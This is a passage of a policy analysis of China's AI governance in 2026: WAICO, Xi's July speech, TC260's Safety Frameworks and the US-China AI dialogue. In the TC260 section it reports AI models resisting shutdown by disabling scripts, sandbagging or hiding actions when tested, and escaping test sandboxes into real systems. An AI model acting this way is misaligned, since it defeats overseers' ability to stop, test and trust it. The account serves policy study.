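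WAICO can also provide AI itself. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks the evidence so far suggests that it brings together projects China was already running with individual countries, and that reading it mainly as a maker of norms may be the wrong starting point. On this reading, Beijing would gain new openings for Chinese AI and "a standing constituency for its UN positions". The 37 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's members, so they could matter in a General Assembly vote on AI but couldn't carry it alone.

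For now the rivalry with the UN has little bearing on limits, because neither side is negotiating any. Magliveras writes that the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue cannot produce binding law and that no treaty to regulate AI is under discussion there. WAICO's practical work, which includes spreading open-source AI, could matter more. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to prompt into breaking their safety rules than comparable Western ones. Spreading such models without better testing would make a later cap on capabilities harder to enforce, though WAICO could do some good without banning anything if it led its members to demand rigorous tests.

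### Xi's speech of July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi (2026) made four points in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, on innovation, security, respect for different civilisations and global governance. Most of the material relevant to limits is in the point on security, including the sentence on the security bottom line and permanent human control.

In the next sentence Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He named no country, but he was fairly clearly referring to the United States, which justifies its chip controls on national security grounds.

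The two sentences are compatible as long as a ban binds every country equally, but they would conflict over enforcement. If a group of states agreed not to train models above a certain capability, and to withhold advanced chips from any country that refused inspections, the members would call this a safeguard for everyone. Beijing, if it had stayed out, could call it overstretched national security, and the speech gives no test for deciding who is right.

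The specific pledges in the speech all concern development. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes, build cooperation centres with six regional groupings and help 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings. Xi also wanted a global governance framework based on consensus "at an early date", but gave no dates or numbers for anything on safety. The same day, China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, published an international AI plan with eight lines of action. Only one mainly concerns safety, and its measures are cooperation on safety governance, shared information on cyber threats, joint emergency response and the prevention of misuse.

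The conference's Chair's Statement went a little further than the speech. The text reprinted in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) calls on the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and to deploy their most advanced models safely. It also says that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, must have "clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries". The call for prudence covers development, which most Chinese texts on civilian AI leave alone, but it does not tell companies or their governments what to refrain from building. A chair's statement also doesn't commit the more than 100 other countries that attended.

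The sentence on loss of control comes near the end of the speech and is, in the official English, a call for countries to "constantly refine measures" against that danger. Xi described Chinese AI as a "fine steed" that gallops with "both speed and stability", whereas Zhang had spoken of a runaway horse. The speech does not specify who would judge that the measures had fallen behind, or who could then tell a laboratory to stop.

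## Warnings about loss of control and the reply to calls for a slowdown, 2024 to December 2026

In his July 2026 speech, Xi asked for measures against loss of control but didn't describe what losing control would look like. TC260, the standards committee under China's internet regulator, has described it in much more detail. It has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and each version describes the danger more concretely than the last.

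### Three versions of the Safety Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers uncontrollable AI in one sentence, at the end of a list of ethical risks that begins with discrimination. It describes a future AI that might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. The framework's remedies for ethical risks hardly address this scenario. It recommends that developers check data and outputs for discrimination, and that systems in key sectors such as government have emergency controls.

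Two other proposals in version 1.0 come closer to a limit. TC260 recommended that developers keep sensitive data on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data, which would restrict what a model can learn. It also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached "a certain threshold", and requiring safety protection for them from design to maintenance. It gave no number for the threshold, and companies could exceed it if they registered.

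The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, compares this with version 2.0, from September 2025, in which TC260 wrote that AI might make a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence and then gather resources, copy itself and try to gain power. A leap would be harder to manage than steady progress because developers might not see a mild form of a dangerous ability before the severe one. TC260 also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its governance principles.

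The second version proposed more remedies. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that a new appendix called for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, though these only help if the AI does not interfere with them.

Version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, takes up that problem. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour cites industry reports of three kinds:

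- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
- Some broke out of their test environments to get better scores, and intruded into real systems outside.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder for people to control and interrupt AI, and harder to trust safety tests. It doesn't name the models. The Straits Times mentions an intrusion that July by escaped OpenAI agents and an August test at Britain's AI Security Institute in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox.

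In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, which speeds up the next round. It adds that people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond their ability to foresee and control it. Version 1.0 had placed uncontrollable AI in the future, whereas version 3.0 describes this acceleration as having begun.

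The general principles of version 3.0 call for active research into "consensus norms" (共识性准则, *gongshixing zhunze*) for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Such norms could become the basis of an international limit, but TC260 doesn't call for negotiations or suggest anything that the norms should forbid. The other change in the principles is small. In 2024 the committee promised to act promptly against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and it has now added risks to human survival and development.

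TC260 sorts dangers into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology; risks in its application; and secondary risks, which arise from AI's wider effects on society. Section 2.3 covers the secondary risks, and the introduction to the chapter places AI's escape from human control among them. When a foreign ministry spokesperson promises to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, the phrase therefore includes the possibility that humans lose control of AI.

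Versions 1.0 and 3.0 together describe every danger in the five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists drew up in Beijing in March 2024. Version 1.0 covers replication, power seeking and help with weapons, and version 3.0 covers self-improvement, deception of examiners and autonomous cyberattacks. However, TC260 presents these as risks to manage, whereas the scientists wanted to rule them out. For example, if a company discovered that its new model consistently hid its abilities from testers, it should not have that model under the scientists' rule on deception. TC260's principles and its account of model risks would have the company respond to this as a hazard, but they don't forbid the ability.

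The Safety Framework is guidance, not law, so a Chinese company could ignore even a clear prohibition in it until a regulator made that prohibition binding.

The term "loss of control" is also used loosely. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature. In version 1.0, TC260 used the same English phrase for failures of systems such as self-driving cars after improper use or an outside attack. In version 3.0, the principle on preventing loss of control covers misbehaving AI agents and also demands that AI always stay under human control. An official who promises to prevent loss of control may therefore mean anything from an agent that deletes the wrong files to an AI that humans can no longer control.

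### Real concern or symbolism?

Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, read version 2.0 as evidence that people in the Chinese system really are worried. They argue that TC260 was writing mainly for a domestic audience, which makes the warnings less likely to be diplomacy. TC260 published the text during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a plan for spreading AI through the economy. Version 1.0 had led to a draft programme of Chinese technical standards within four months. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 list leading laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, which would have to follow any resulting standards.

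Most of this also applies to version 3.0. TC260 released it at the opening of the 2026 Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and its long list of risks with technical countermeasures was probably not written to impress foreign diplomats.

Still, a sceptic can make a strong case from the same material that the talk of catastrophe makes Beijing look responsible while Chinese companies build as fast as they can. Beijing gives up nothing by issuing warnings in a non-binding text. China's binding AI rules have mostly served to control politically sensitive content, and the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention are about labelling AI-generated material, not keeping AI under control. In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务, *diyi yaowu*). Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both list foreign export controls among the safety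 risks of AI, so at least part of the list is a complaint about American policy.

Sheehan and Singer concede that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that its safety rhetoric had been mainly symbolic, although the technical detail of version 2.0 might be a sign of change. They also point out that AI that escapes human control escapes the Communist Party's control too. Beijing's worry is therefore probably sincere, even if it is self-interested.

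Later events suggest that the concern is real. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's AI coordinator, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

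This does not mean that Beijing wants an international limit, since a government can fear uncontrollable AI and still choose to rely on its own regulators. Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 allowed China to lead by example but did not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. Version 3.0 goes a little further by mentioning shared norms on catastrophic risk, and it names WAICO as a platform for cooperation on AI safety.

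### Two answers in two days

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, the heads of three American AI companies called on the industry to slow down work on the most advanced systems. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Amodei also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten US national security.

Chinese officials had a similar worry about the United States. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a government outlet that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in China. A Chinese slowdown would not obviously reduce the danger he described unless the United States slowed down too.

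Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the Americans on 14 September. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI, and asked all parties to promote its open and inclusive development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents his statement as a reaction to both the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's remarks about China. Guo did not say which of the two he considered fear-mongering.

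TC260 released version 3.0 on the same day, probably by coincidence. The committee had published the previous version in the same week of the year, and a document this long would almost certainly have taken more than a weekend to write.

On 15 September a reporter asked about the slowdown again, and about how China assessed the risks. Guo gave a longer and milder answer than before. He repeated Xi's July call to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against AI "getting out of control" and pointed to version 3.0 as an example of China's work on the problem. According to Xinhua, he also said that no single country or enterprise could develop effective solutions on its own, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

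Guo's two seemingly conflicting answers are compatible if he was criticizing the American framing of the danger on Monday. A Chinese committee had described the risk of uncontrollable AI in detail that day, and Guo acknowledged it the next, so he probably didn't mean that warnings about it were fear-mongering. His other two words, "confrontation" and "competition", also fit Amodei's argument about a Chinese lead much better than they fit a warning about uncontrollable AI. Beijing's position seems to be that the danger is real, but that American companies shouldn't use it to justify holding China back or decide by themselves how to address it.

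Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in either answer, as Xinhua reported them. His remark about no single country or enterprise leaves room for a slowdown that all countries agree on. It could equally be a way to put off the question, since the UN was not negotiating a slowdown and Guo didn't propose that it should. He also didn't say what Chinese laboratories would do if American ones slowed down first.

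The Global Times was much harsher, attacking Anthropic's call as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Guo did not use that phrase in either reply. A reader who combined the commentary with Guo's first reply and missed the second would conclude that Beijing had rejected the whole idea of a slowdown.

Anthropic had also proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. China has made no such proposal, according to The Straits Times, though its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and envisage outsiders testing and auditing open models. A foreign government has little reason to trust an assessment when the developer chose the assessor. Tests of open models are more useful to it, because foreign researchers can run them without asking anyone in China for access.

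### The Washington summit

A week later, Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and President Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

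The two governments described the dialogue in different terms. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also uses "AI" and does not mention "Super Intelligence".

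The American name uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The word usually means AI far more capable than any human. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term. Beijing's own statement kept the old one. The name is therefore not evidence that China has agreed to discuss limits on superhuman systems.

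The incident channel may prove more useful than the dialogue. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also relies on each government to report its own accidents. It would help after an accident, but it would not restrict what either country may build.

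ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit but cited experts who thought the working-level contacts were important. On 28 September Guo said China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue. Xinhua's Japanese service reports that he again stressed the UN's central role, so Beijing was presenting the bilateral talks as a supplement to the UN process.

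### What happened in November

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, told the reporter to ask the department in charge but did not name it, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

By 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports him saying that the two countries were still setting up the channel for incidents. A few days later the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. China News Service reports that Mao responded on 16 November that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子). This repeated almost word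 for word the 2023 Initiative's complaint about exclusive groups.

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention the dialogue, its November round or the incident channel.

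Both governments had announced a date for the November round, but there appears to be no public report that it took place or produced a result. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may have treated the leaders' meeting as a substitute. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described an understanding on military AI, but his account concerned what the leaders themselves had said.

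BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a stronger version, in which Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Beijing's account doesn't include the phrase, and the article doesn't specify what the guardrails would be, so it is weak evidence of a Chinese commitment. Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi can therefore call for coordination with little risk that Washington will ask him to accept a binding rule.

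The APEC leaders adopted two texts relevant to technology. The first, the Shenzhen Outlook, is a general statement of aims. A summary published with APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) on a Sichuan news site lists subjects including trade, supply chains, the digital economy, energy, food and anti-corruption work, and doesn't single out AI. The second, announced in Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), is about technology and jobs.

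A statement on AI from a forum that China hosted in Chengdu on 24 July is a better guide to what APEC's members can agree on. APEC (2026) encouraged AI development that puts safety first, wider adoption, training, cross-border data flows and "market-oriented" policies. It also asked members to support open-source models that have strong safeguards during development and deployment. This condition is an improvement on the 2023 Initiative, which simply favoured open-source sharing. The statement's Chinese text contains no prohibition and no sentence on human control, even though China hosted the forum and regularly uses that phrase elsewhere.

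On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It is unclear whether Beijing has replied. China should find the principle easy to accept, since Xi had put it to Trump in almost the same words eleven days earlier. But the compact would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Beijing has accepted disclosure only in outline, through its channel with Washington, and would have to decide whether foreigners could carry out the checks.
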